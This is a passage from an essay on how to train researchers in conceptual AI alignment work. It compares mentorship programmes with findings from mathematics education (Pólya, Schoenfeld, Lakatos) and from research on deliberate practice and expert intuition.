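Another LessWrong writer copied the apprenticeship and called it a disaster for both the writer and most of the apprentices. The writer then took on teenage "squires" instead, gave them tedious jobs and didn't try to teach them anything. One went from spellchecking blog posts to negotiating a business deal within a month. The failed imitation suggests that the format doesn't work by itself, but we can't tell much from it about why.

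### Teams of three, and workshops by the hour

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes teaching a larger group at SERI MATS in summer 2022. He put participants in teams of three, made up of a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who facilitated and wrote up the team's work. He thought that in larger groups someone always ends up watching. Working with Aysajan and then with these teams convinced him that about three people working full-time on the same problem in one room stay far more focused than people in other arrangements.

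By using teams, Wentworth also partly retreated from the case for training. In 2021 he had wanted to give one person many skills, but a year later he divided the skills among three people because few people are strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing. He encouraged team members to do one another's jobs some of the time, but he still had to recruit for each role. Theorists were the hardest to recognise because aspiring theorists usually explain their ideas badly.

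Participants told Wentworth they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but this doesn't settle his doubt about whether the skills last. His workshop on designing quick experiments relied heavily on his own feedback, so another mentor might not be able to run it from the instructions alone.

*Content and Takeaways*, a participant's account, describes a later round that met online four days a week for six weeks. Most sessions lasted about an hour and some lasted two, so the course took between 24 and 48 hours in total. It covered experiments, writing, theory and strategy. Prototypical examples now came before framing.

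The session closest to deconfusion was about "boundaries", a concept that the researcher Andrew Critch had argued was missing from the theory of agents. Groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. Everyone then took one group's definition and made it more precise or looked for outright mistakes. Finally, they asked what would go wrong if someone relied heavily on the definition. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but the participant enjoyed the exercise and was surprised at how easily interesting ideas came.

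Other sessions required knowledge that the participant didn't have. The first game tree was hard because they didn't already know many alignment proposals, and they made little progress in a week of experiments on a small neural network. Wentworth agreed that many exercises had needed more time, and another participant recalled struggling with the same ones.

The participant judged the exercises mainly by whether they produced ideas and seemed worth repeating. This feedback is useful for designing a course, but it doesn't measure skill, since someone can enjoy defining a concept's boundaries without getting better at defining the next concept.

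### A year with Nate Soares

A team at MIRI spent much longer on deconfusion. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, later joined by three others, did research under Nate Soares's loose mentorship from September 2022 to September 2023. Four of the six look back on it in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023).

They started with the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't, and ended up studying how an idealised agent would think. They usually took up a problem, decided after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it. Kwa felt they learned very little from those failures.

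As Kwa describes Soares's method, the researcher finds two intuitions in tension, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then explores concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the tension is gone. The team practised on free will. Asher drives past a cliff without swerving and feels that swerving was possible, but in a deterministic universe it wasn't. To Kwa this was just a confusion about the word "could". That seems right, but resolving the confusion also requires separating the word's meanings. "Asher could have swerved" may mean that Asher would have swerved if Asher had decided to, or that the exact state of the universe allowed either outcome. Only the first can be true in a deterministic universe. Kwa felt much more competent at analysing a pair of intuitions after the training, but never learned how Soares found a pair worth analysing.

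Jeremy Gillen, another member of the team, gives an example that went better. Gillen wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. One candidate represented the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, so the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave its goal mostly unchanged. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Looking inside a box before choosing it is only worthwhile if the agent might choose differently afterwards, so the agent has to model its own future planning. Trying to fix this led the team to problems that had motivated earlier MIRI work, including logical induction. The team discovered nothing new to the field, but finding known problems on their own was good practice for finding new ones.

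The team disagreed about how much they had learned. Kwa was underwhelmed by the output and frustrated by the process. Gillen reported never having learned so much in six months, but called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Barnett's view was somewhere between the two. Barnett can now partly predict why Soares would reject a proposal, and finds some of their own earlier thinking fuzzy. But this may mostly show that Barnett absorbed Soares's picture of the problem, not that Barnett learned to clear up new confusions. Kwa also points out that the whole field gained more concrete research directions that year, so the mentoring may not fully explain a better view of the problem.

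Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. He withheld most of his detailed models because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. If Wentworth is right that mentees learn some skills only by watching, this was a serious handicap. Kwa says the team learned to disagree with Soares less because he looked distressed when he thought they had misunderstood something.

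Soares replied that he had never offered a full mentorship. He had been happy to fund Hebbar and his friends but reluctant to give them much personal attention, and they had compromised on occasional attention. The year is therefore weak evidence of what a committed mentor could achieve.

### Shimi trains himself, then others

In 2022 Shimi set aside two months to train himself, without a mentor. One of his aims was to build a mental library of good deconfusions and learn general techniques from them. He planned to read widely, from the philosophy of science to the principles of animation, and to publish several posts a week. He said this wasn't training with particular exercises. Shimi's *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist* collects seven posts from the project, including the introduction, on subjects such as intuition pumps and the analogy that helped start thermodynamics. Judging by their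 titles, none of the posts assesses whether the training worked.

Shimi also ran Refine, a programme at the AI safety company Conjecture. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Refine borrowed the idea of a startup incubator and began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science. It aimed to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Shimi concluded that none of the first five participants had met this target, and he planned no second round, although all five told him they had got a lot out of the programme.

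He blamed recruitment from a few similar online communities, insufficiently strict selection, and his own teaching, which had mostly consisted of discussing ideas and giving feedback. He now thought participants should have started with explicit exercises and with finding as many flaws as possible in models of alignment. Refine is unusual in having had a target it could clearly miss, but the target was so demanding that a participant could have become much better at deconfusion and still have counted as a failure.

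### How much should the mentor decide?

After working with Aysajan, Wentworth favoured assigning problems. Choosing a good research problem is hard, and a beginner who spends months on it isn't practising anything else. He is just as directive in workshops, where his rule is that partners should insist on examples to the point of being annoying. But he doesn't want mentees to depend on him. When they get stuck, he tries to help before they lose too much time, then explains the general pattern behind the mistake so that they can recognise it themselves.

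In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that mentors of very motivated people experiment with advice that is firm but as abstract as possible. A climbing coach, for example, might tell a climber to try a wider variety of methods instead of saying where to put a foot. Benson-Tilsen thinks the field has failed even to state its problems well, so mentees will have to find ways of thinking that their mentors don't have. Specific instructions would lead them back to the mentor's way. Such instructions can also teach a bad general lesson. A mentor who recommends trusting a certain expert on a key question is in effect telling the mentee to defer to somebody about it.

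The two approaches are more alike than they sound. Suppose a mentee defines an optimizer as anything that makes some outcome more likely. Wentworth's annoying partner would ask for one particular optimizer. Benson-Tilsen's mentor might say, "You only ever test your definitions on machines. Try other kinds of things." Neither would mention the bottle cap, because the mentee is meant to discover that counterexample. The approaches differ more in who chooses the problem and how often the mentor interrupts.

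Kwa and Gillen had a similar argument from the mentee's side. Kwa wished someone had "spoon-fed" them concrete computer science problems, but admitted that this didn't fit a project whose goal was deconfusion. Gillen found the complaint odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of what they were there to learn. Kwa answered that people should practise on tasks where they succeed at least half the time, and that theirs were much too hard. Both can be right, because instead of a concrete problem, a mentor can assign a confusion that is easy enough to clear up.

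Barnett thought the team had lost months on work that Soares didn't find promising. One of Barnett's guesses was that Soares held back to see whether they would find good directions by themselves. Holding back is a sensible way to test people's research taste, but it trains them poorly because they don't get the help that training is supposed to provide.

There is too little evidence to settle the matter. Wentworth changed his mind mainly because of one apprentice, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't know whether any of their mentoring worked. Wentworth was also talking mostly about beginners, and Benson-Tilsen about people who are already very active. A mentor could follow both by assigning problems at first and giving more abstract advice later, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

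### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

The current theory programmes describe whom they want in more detail than how they teach. MATS (formerly SERI MATS) told applicants to its autumn 2026 theory track that finding the right formalization would be part of the work. Abram Demski's agent foundations stream offered each mentee a weekly hour alone with him and a weekly two-hour group meeting, with a topic settled by the second of ten weeks. Those meetings add up to 18 hours over six weeks, about the same as Soares's team got in one intensive week. But meeting weekly gives Demski a chance to notice a mentee's mistake within a few days.

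Demski told applicants that their fit would be roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. People without mathematical skill would struggle to produce or check proofs, and people without philosophical skill might not see which assumptions and theorems were interesting. Seeing what is interesting is much of what deconfusion requires, but MATS doesn't describe a method for teaching it.

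*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) gives a more detailed account of the first fellowship run by Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group. Four fellows did about 1,000 hours of paid work between them and spent most of the first three months getting up to speed. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair let them follow their own interests, and they chose four different projects. As a result, they collaborated less, and Altair couldn't keep up with all four projects closely enough to help much. He later thought some of the fellows would have been equally happy with other projects. This is a different reason from Wentworth's for limiting mentees' freedom, because one mentor can struggle to keep up with four projects even when all of them are good choices.

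Dovetail's later fellowships lasted ten weeks, and Dovetail (2025) estimated that people need about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. Dovetail also treated the fellowship as an extended work trial, so selection continued during the training. Dovetail (2026) describes many of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that fellows must first translate them into a suitable formalism.

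How much deconfusion a fellow practises depends on the project. One project suggested in 2025 starts from a precise statement, a published theorem in information theory, and extends it from one time step to several. Another requires the fellow to produce a precise statement by formalizing the "fragility of value", the idea that getting human values slightly wrong could lose most of what people care about. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists the winter cohort's closing talks, which include an extension of a published theorem and an introduction to an existing field, both closer to the first kind.

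PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, provides less evidence. Its organisers published reflections on their first summer programme but chose not to discuss what the fellows produced.

AFFINE, a month-long seminar in the Czech countryside in spring 2026, moved furthest from relying on a single mentor. In *affine a retrospective*, the organisers argue that good mentors are scarce and that following one discourages the independence a new researcher needs. The thirty participants mostly taught one another, using an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain. *affine event prep* describes a week with four days of talks and workshops and two days of unconference-style sessions, for which participants set the programme.

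The organisers wanted people to think about the whole alignment problem without worrying about output, but participants didn't believe them at first. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through to tell everyone to stop trying to produce things. The organisers believe they eventually succeeded but admit they can't measure it, and point instead to how many whiteboards people filled. A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. In a testimonial published by AFFINE, one participant praised having time to wander through interesting ideas. The high ratings may not reflect the training itself, since people would probably enjoy a month in a chateau with thirty clever people whatever it taught, and the organisers themselves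 warn against taking the numbers seriously.

They want the next seminar to have fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard. They also plan to introduce the hard problems at the start, run workshops on skills such as Builder/Breaker, and give each participant a mentor.

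## What mathematics teaching learned about problem-solving, from Pólya to Schoenfeld

None of these programmes compared its participants with similar people who did not receive the training. Mathematics teachers have made such comparisons for a related skill, working on a problem without having a method for solving it. They started from a short book of advice by the mathematician George Pólya. Mathematicians readily agreed with the advice, but teaching it was much harder.

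### Pólya's advice on one problem

Pólya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, divided the work into four phases: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out, and review the finished solution. He also offered a collection of heuristics, methods that often help but guarantee nothing. They are easiest to see on a problem. What is the sum of

1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … + 1/(n(n + 1))?

**Understanding.** Pólya first asks about the unknown, the data and the condition that connects them. Here the unknown is a formula for the total that works for any n, and the data are the terms.

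**Planning.** Pólya suggests solving a simpler problem first if you can't solve the original. Here, that means adding only the first few terms. One term gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and four give 4/5, so the sum of n terms is probably n/(n + 1).

**Carrying out the plan.** Pólya asks whether you can prove each step as well as see it. Suppose the formula is right for the first k terms, so they add up to k/(k + 1). The next term is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and adding it gives (k² + 2k + 1)/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which simplifies to (k + 1)/(k + 2), the formula for k + 1 terms. Since the formula is right for one term, it is right for two, and so on.

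**Looking back.** Can you get the result another way? Each term is a difference; for example, 1/(2 × 3) = 1/2 − 1/3. The sum is therefore (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + …, and everything cancels except 1 − 1/(n + 1). Can you use the method elsewhere? It also works on 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n + 1)!, where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. Each term k/(k + 1)! equals 1/k! − 1/(k + 1)!, so the total is 1 − 1/(n + 1)!. Unlike the first proof, the second shows why the formula is true, and its method solves a harder problem with little extra work.

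### Why students couldn't use it

Attempts to teach such heuristics mostly disappointed up to the end of the 1970s. Two studies reviewed in Schoenfeld's *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) found that supposedly general heuristics didn't transfer to new areas of mathematics. In others, students who used heuristics did only slightly better on tests. Edward Begle concluded in 1979 that useful strategies depended so much on the problem and the student that teaching the same few to everybody was far too simplistic. Allen Newell used the phrase "Polya revered and Polya ignored" to sum up how researchers in artificial intelligence admired Pólya's book without building on it.

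Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who moved into education research, thought that Pólya's descriptions were detailed enough for people to recognise a heuristic when someone used it, but not for a beginner to use it. Flynn had much the same problem with disentanglement, which he could recognise but not explain.

The advice to "try special cases" shows what is missing. Suppose a student is asked how reversing a polynomial's coefficients, so that 2 + 3x + x² becomes 1 + 3x + 2x², changes its roots (the values of x that make it zero). A student who has just summed the series might try n = 1, 2, 3 again, where n is now the highest power of x. The first case contains a hint, but the second needs the quadratic formula and the third is much harder. The helpful special cases are polynomials that are easy to factor. For example, (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) has the roots −1/2, −4 and 2/3. Reversing its coefficients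 gives (x + 2)(4x + 1)(3 − 2x), with the roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2. Each root has become its reciprocal, which is easy to prove once the student suspects it.

A third problem needs a different kind of special case. The problem is to find where a sequence settles if each number is the average of the two before it. Starting with 0 and 1 gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and so on, approaching 2/3. Other starting numbers only shift and stretch this pattern, so every such sequence settles two-thirds of the way from its first number to its second.

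"Try special cases" covers at least three separate instructions. If the problem contains a whole number n, try 1, 2, 3. If it is about roots, try polynomials that factor. If it involves a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, start with 0 and 1. Schoenfeld thought a dozen more would be easy to find, and that almost all of Pólya's heuristics covered many separate instructions in the same way.

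Students can pick the right heuristic and still go wrong at several points. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes students who had to prove that a, b, c and d are all equal if a² + b² + c² + d² = ab + bc + cd + da. Many sensibly tried a version with two variables but chose a² + b² = ab. The version that helps is a² + b² = ab + ba, which rearranges to (a − b)² = 0 and suggests writing the original as a sum of squares too. Pólya's advice to use a simpler problem takes one sentence, but to follow it a student has to think of doing so, invent some candidates, choose the right one, solve it, and work out how the solution helps with the original.

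### Testing the diagnosis on seven students

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether naming the strategies affects students' performance. Seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley spent the same amount of time over two weeks on the same 20 problems and saw the same solutions. Four, chosen at random, also got a list of five strategies and notes showing where each solution used one. Schoenfeld used tape recordings for most of the teaching so that his enthusiasm couldn't favour either group.

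Before the training, the four students had solved 2, 0, 2 and 0 of five test problems. Afterwards they solved 5, 2, 4 and 2 of five new ones. The three untrained students went from 2, 1 and 2 to 2, 2 and 1. All four trained students improved more than any untrained student, which would happen by chance once in 35 times. But two of the four still solved only two problems after the training, the same number as the best untrained students.

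One test problem was to find how many subsets a set of n objects has. Trying n = 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, 4 and 8, which practically gives the answer. All four trained students solved it. None of the untrained students tried small cases, although they had seen four solutions that used this method and could later recite some of the practice problems almost word for word. Like Gick and Holyoak's students with the general's story, they remembered the material but didn't think to use it.

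The trained students had some help in thinking of which strategy to use. They kept the list of strategies in front of them during the test, and every five minutes a voice told them to stop, look over their work and consult it. One student who knew how to reduce the number of variables spent the first five minutes of a problem on hopeless algebra, and used the strategy only after the interruption. Schoenfeld acknowledged that several problems would have gone unsolved without the interruptions. His lesson on breaking a problem into subgoals failed, and he blamed himself for treating a whole family of skills as one strategy.

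Choosing a method is a separate skill from using one, even when the methods are few and simple. The integral of x/(x² − 9) takes one line if you substitute u = x² − 9, but a calculus student may start on a laborious technique because it fits the shape of the expression. Schoenfeld gave half of a calculus class a procedure for choosing a technique, with no extra teaching in the techniques themselves, and told the rest to study as usual. The students given the procedure studied less, an average of 7.1 hours compared with 8.8, but did significantly better on the test.

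### Twenty minutes in the wrong direction

Schoenfeld used the term "control" for the ability to decide what to pursue and when to give it up. He recorded more than a hundred attempts by high-school and college students at unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of them, the students read the problem, quickly picked an approach and stuck to it until time ran out. One pair worked for the full 20 minutes without making progress. When Schoenfeld asked how their calculation would have helped, they couldn't tell him.

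He also recorded a mathematician solving a difficult two-part problem that the vast majority of the students failed to solve. The mathematician remembered fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students and had plenty of bad ideas. But he spent more than half his time making sense of the problem, kept commenting aloud on how it was going, and dropped ideas that led nowhere.

In Schoenfeld's course, small groups worked on problems for about a third of the class time while he walked around the room. At any moment he might ask them three questions:

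- What exactly are you doing?
- Why are you doing it?
- How does it help you, and what will you do with the result?

At first the students had no answers. Because he kept asking, they began preparing answers in advance, and by the end of the semester they were discussing the questions out of habit. One pair he recorded after the course made two bad choices, the second of which led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation. Then one of them suggested abandoning it and starting again, and they soon found a solution.

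After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern, and students solved more problems. That figure isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier 60%, because the recordings behind the 60% included high-school students. Schoenfeld reported in 1982 that students on the course also improved relative to a control group, both at solving problems and at thinking of plausible approaches, but he gave no figures. He had designed and taught the course himself. The course probably helped, but it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the three questions and how much from a semester of hard problems with an unusually attentive teacher.

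Schoenfeld and Herrmann (1982) looked at whether such a course changes what students see in a problem. Students sorted problems into groups of similar ones before and after a month of intensive training. Schoenfeld's illustration uses three problems:

1. Prove that two lines that aren't parallel meet in only one point.
2. Count the lines through pairs of 22 points, no three of which are in a line.
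3. Prove that a function has only one inverse.

A beginner may pair the two problems about lines, while a mathematician is more likely to pair the two that ask for a proof that something is unique, because proof by contradiction suits both. Before the course, students sorted problems mostly by the words and objects in them. Afterwards they sorted more like experts, by the principles or methods that would solve the problems. A mentor could use a similar sorting task, though students may partly learn the categories their teacher favours.

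Schoenfeld describes a later study of control with less clear-cut results. Frank Lester and colleagues spent 16.1 hours over 12 weeks teaching two classes of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds to monitor their own work. They concluded that such teaching works best within a particular subject and needs regular practice over a long period. The teacher found it hard to watch over students, help them and set an example at the same time, especially when the students were struggling with basic mathematics.

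Schoenfeld hoped that others would break each of Pólya's heuristics into parts and find out how much teaching each part needed. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, reports that this work never got done. He blames changing fashions in education research and the little credit universities give for large, practical team projects. He still regards his course as proof that students can learn these problem-solving skills, but much of the evidence comes from one teacher and doesn't show that ordinary teachers can get the same results.

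### Predictions for deconfusion training

If mentees resemble Schoenfeld's students, "look for a counterexample" is too general an instruction. Counterexamples to definitions of optimization suggest some more specific ones. If a definition compares the world with and without the system, a mentee can add a backup that would take over, like the office's second thermostat. If it depends on whether the system makes some outcome more likely, they can trace the system's effects until they reach something absurd, as Filan did from his liver to his bank balance. If it produces a score, they can calculate the score for the opposite goal, as Shimi did. Each instruction specifies the kind of definition it applies to, so a mentee learns when to use it as well as how.

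Wentworth's advice to "wiggle" an example in every possible way would benefit from the same treatment. In the party example, changing the date and the number of messages exposed the faults, but a mentee might easily change the food and the music instead. His framing exercises are already narrow, but the calculus experiment suggests adding a session on choosing between frames. Mentees would look at a dozen unfamiliar systems and say only which frame they would try first and why.

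Benson-Tilsen's abstract advice is at least as general as Pólya's, and Schoenfeld's results suggest that it will help mainly people who already have several methods. But Schoenfeld also complained about textbooks that teach "look for a pattern" and then set twenty exercises on finding patterns. Students who do these exercises are following a recipe, so they get no practice at facing a problem without one. A mentor who drills the backup-thermostat move until mentees apply it to every definition would create the same problem.

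Schoenfeld describes how John Clement and colleagues asked 17 experienced engineers to write an equation for "for every four people who bought sandwiches, there were five who bought hamburgers". Nine gave the correct equation, 5S = 4H. The usual mistake is to copy the word order and write 4S = 5H. The next day, all 17 correctly wrote a computer program that took the number of people drinking spirits at a party and calculated the number drinking beer from a similar ratio. They had the same skills on both days, but writing a program forced them to decide what goes in and what comes out. This supports Wentworth's imaginary fast computer, an exercise that alignment mentors already use, although writing down a ratio is much easier than writing down what a user means by an instruction.

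Control in conceptual work could begin with the same three questions. Suppose a mentee spends a morning proving that a measure of goal-directedness doesn't change when a system's states get new names. The mentee can say exactly what they are doing and why: a good measure shouldn't depend on names. But if every rival measure also has this property, the proof won't help choose between them, and the mentee should probably stop. A facilitator can ask these questions without supplying ideas, and so can a mentor who doesn't know the answer.

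Knowing when to abandon an approach is harder in conceptual work than in Schoenfeld's classroom, where 20 minutes of fruitless algebra was a clear enough sign to stop. Someone who keeps ideas vague on purpose, as Garrabrant does, might drop a good idea before anyone can explain it if they ask "How does it help?" every hour. A mentee could instead decide at the start when to review an approach and what would count as progress by then. At the review, they could write down why they are continuing or giving up.

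Besides heuristics and control, Schoenfeld (2014) attributes success and failure in problem-solving to what people know and what they believe about the subject and themselves. Students who had only done short exercises came to believe that any problem takes five minutes or less, and gave up on problems they could have solved. A mentee trained only in ten-minute sessions on defining "boundary" may similarly come to believe that any confusion can be resolved quickly.

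### When nobody has stated the problem

Pólya's advice begins with "What is the unknown?" Someone who is confused about agency can't answer that, and if they could, much of their work would be done. Schoenfeld's students always had a question that made sense and a solution they could check. He lists this among the limits of his research, because he chose the problems and fixed the goals, while outside the laboratory both tend to change as people work. Selden and Selden similarly point out that studies comparing experts with novices have often used textbook problems. Experts may know the subject so well that they solve these almost automatically.

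His course did give students some practice at asking questions. In the first week they filled a three-by-three grid with the numbers 1 to 9 so that every row, column and diagonal had the same total. Then they asked what else was possible, such as whether other numbers could give a total of 87 or 88. In any such grid, the total is three times the number in the centre, so whole numbers can make 87 but not 88. The students were finding problems as well as solving them, but the words in their questions never changed meaning.

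In Lakatos (1963), *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the words do change meaning. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who dedicated the work partly to Pólya, wrote it as a classroom argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class conjectures that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. With one face gone, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces should be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Finally, the teacher removes triangles from the outside one by one, in an order that also keeps the total the same,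 until a single triangle remains. Its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it, which has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Downing (2019), in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, lists the responses that Lakatos's characters try when a counterexample defeats the conjecture:

- **Surrender** means giving up the conjecture.
- **Monster-barring** means denying that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, usually with a definition invented for the occasion.
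- **Exception-barring** means excluding solids with holes inside them, or retreating to a safe class such as solids with no dents or holes.
- **Monster-adjustment** means describing the object differently so that it obeys the rule, for example by counting the faces of a star-shaped solid as many small triangles.
- **Lemma-incorporation** means finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem.

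The hollow cube can't be stretched flat after losing one face, because its inner surface is still a closed box. The improved theorem is therefore about polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. The class gets this concept, which nobody had in mind at the start, from the proof. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, quotes Lakatos's further rules, which include checking whether the new concept turns up in other proofs and treating the counterexamples as new examples to study. Mathematicians studied the counterexamples about polyhedra in this way, and now use the total to tell different kinds of surface apart.

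Mentees respond to the bottle cap in the same ways. Someone who says that a cap isn't really a "system" is barring a monster, and someone who adds "except for rigid objects" is barring an exception. To do better, they need an argument that uses the definition, such as Filan's reason for worrying about trained networks. The step from "makes the outcome likely" to "might find new ways to bring it about" fails for a bottle cap, so a better definition should include whatever makes that step true. A mentor can ask which step of the argument fails for a counterexample. A mentee who has defined "agent" without using the word in any argument won't be able to answer, and can only keep adding exceptions.

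Lakatos's example is easier than agency in one respect, because everyone in the class can count the corners of a hollow cube, while people disagree about whether a thermostat optimizes anything. Mathematicians also don't always find definitions the way Lakatos describes. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* argues that treating mathematicians' long discussions of how to generalize smooth spaces as a series of proofs and refutations would do them no justice.

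## Whether the conditions for deliberate practice can be met

Schoenfeld could tell his students whether a solution was right, and he always had another problem to set them. Psychologists who study expertise think such feedback and repeated practice matter a great deal. If they are right, a mentor who wants to train deconfusion has to arrange for mentees to make many attempts and quickly find out how each one went.

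### What deliberate practice requires

People often stop improving at a job long before they reach their limit. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, describe typesetters with about ten years' experience whose performance rose by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks once they could earn a bonus for it. Ericsson and his co-authors looked for the conditions under which practice reliably helps, and used "deliberate practice" for activities that meet them. Anders Ericsson later restated the conditions, in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020):

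- The task has a clear goal, which the learner fully understands.
- The learner can do the task alone.
- Every attempt brings immediate feedback that the learner can use to adjust the next one.
- The learner can repeat the same task or similar ones.
- A teacher designs the practice for this particular learner and guides it.

The teacher also has to know how people acquire the skill, to diagnose errors and decide when to move on to something harder. Ericsson uses the term "purposeful practice" for practice that meets all the conditions except having a teacher. Playing tennis with friends and hoping to get better is an example of "naive practice".

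A batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. With a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can work on that weakness several hundred times in three hours.

Feedback helps only learners who can make use of it. A good violin student imagines how a passage should sound, plays it, hears the difference and tries again. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) contrasts such students with children aged seven to nine who were filmed practising alone. The children couldn't recognise their own mistakes, so they played each piece through a few times and hardly improved. A mentee trying to clarify the concept of agency is in a worse position than these children, because their teachers knew how the piece should sound, while no mentor knows what the right account of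 agency is.

Experience doesn't guarantee that a teacher can help. Ericsson's example is a teacher of Tarot reading, whose students are very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures, however hard they practise.

### When to trust a mentor's intuition

A mentor in conceptual alignment research has more to offer than a Tarot teacher, but it is hard to say how much more. Daniel Kahneman is known for his work on biased judgement, and Gary Klein for studying experts who decide well under pressure. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that whether intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise develops only under particular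 conditions.

Nobody learns to predict a fair roulette wheel, even though each result arrives within seconds, because the results follow no pattern. Soil and weather may affect oaks in regular ways, but a forester who plants them could retire before finding out which sites were good.

Conceptual researchers are at best in the forester's position. If a mentor tells twenty mentees that their ideas are dead ends and all twenty drop them, the mentor never learns whether any would have worked, and may become more confident each time. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right.

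The same mentor can be quite reliable on smaller questions. Anyone can check within a minute whether a bottle cap fits a proposed definition of "optimizer", so a mentor who has done this hundreds of times has had plenty of chances to learn. A mentee therefore has reason to accept "your definition includes the bottle cap" more readily than "this approach isn't promising", even if the mentor sounds equally sure of both.

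### How much practice explains

Psychologists also disagree about how much deliberate practice accounts for differences in performance between people. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies, with 11,135 participants, that compared people's total practice with their performance. It reported the share of the variation in performance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.5 means that practice explains 25%. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald later published slightly corrected figures, which *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) repeats.

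Ericsson and Harwell replied that the 88 studies covered much more than deliberate practice, including lectures and watching sport on television. They kept only 14 results, in which people practised alone or with individual coaching to improve the performance the researchers measured. The table gives the share of variation explained in each analysis. The domain figures in the last column are squared correlations.

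| Domain | Macnamara and colleagues, 2014 | Corrected | Ericsson and Harwell, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 25% (5 results) |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 50% (3 results) |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 34% (5 results) |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 10% (1 result) |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | no usable results |
| All | 12% | 14% | 29% |

Ericsson and Harwell then raised their 29% to 61% to allow for errors in the data. People misremember how much they practised, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the share by the reliability of each measure. They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, so 29% ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) is about 61%. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at about 0.7 to 0.8, and using 0.8 for practice gives 46%.

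They also complain that Ericsson kept changing his criteria. He once rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had cited in favour of deliberate practice, then readmitted several by loosening his requirement for a teacher. Their complaint seems justified, but so does Ericsson's objection to counting lectures. With only 14 results left, neither the 46% nor the 61% figure is reliable.

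Neither side has shown that the teacher's part in designing practice makes much difference. In Ericsson and Harwell's own analysis, performance correlated about equally with deliberate practice (0.56) and purposeful practice (0.51). *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the most famous part of the 1993 research, a study of violin students in Berlin, with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which students the professors considered the best. The figures are average hours of practice alone by age 18.

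| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The least accomplished students had again practised least, but the best hadn't practised more than the good ones, and the overall effect was about half the original size. Time spent on teacher-designed exercises explained no more of the differences in accomplishment than time spent practising alone. But all these students had teachers, whose lessons presumably also influenced what they did alone, so this doesn't mean that violinists can do without teachers.

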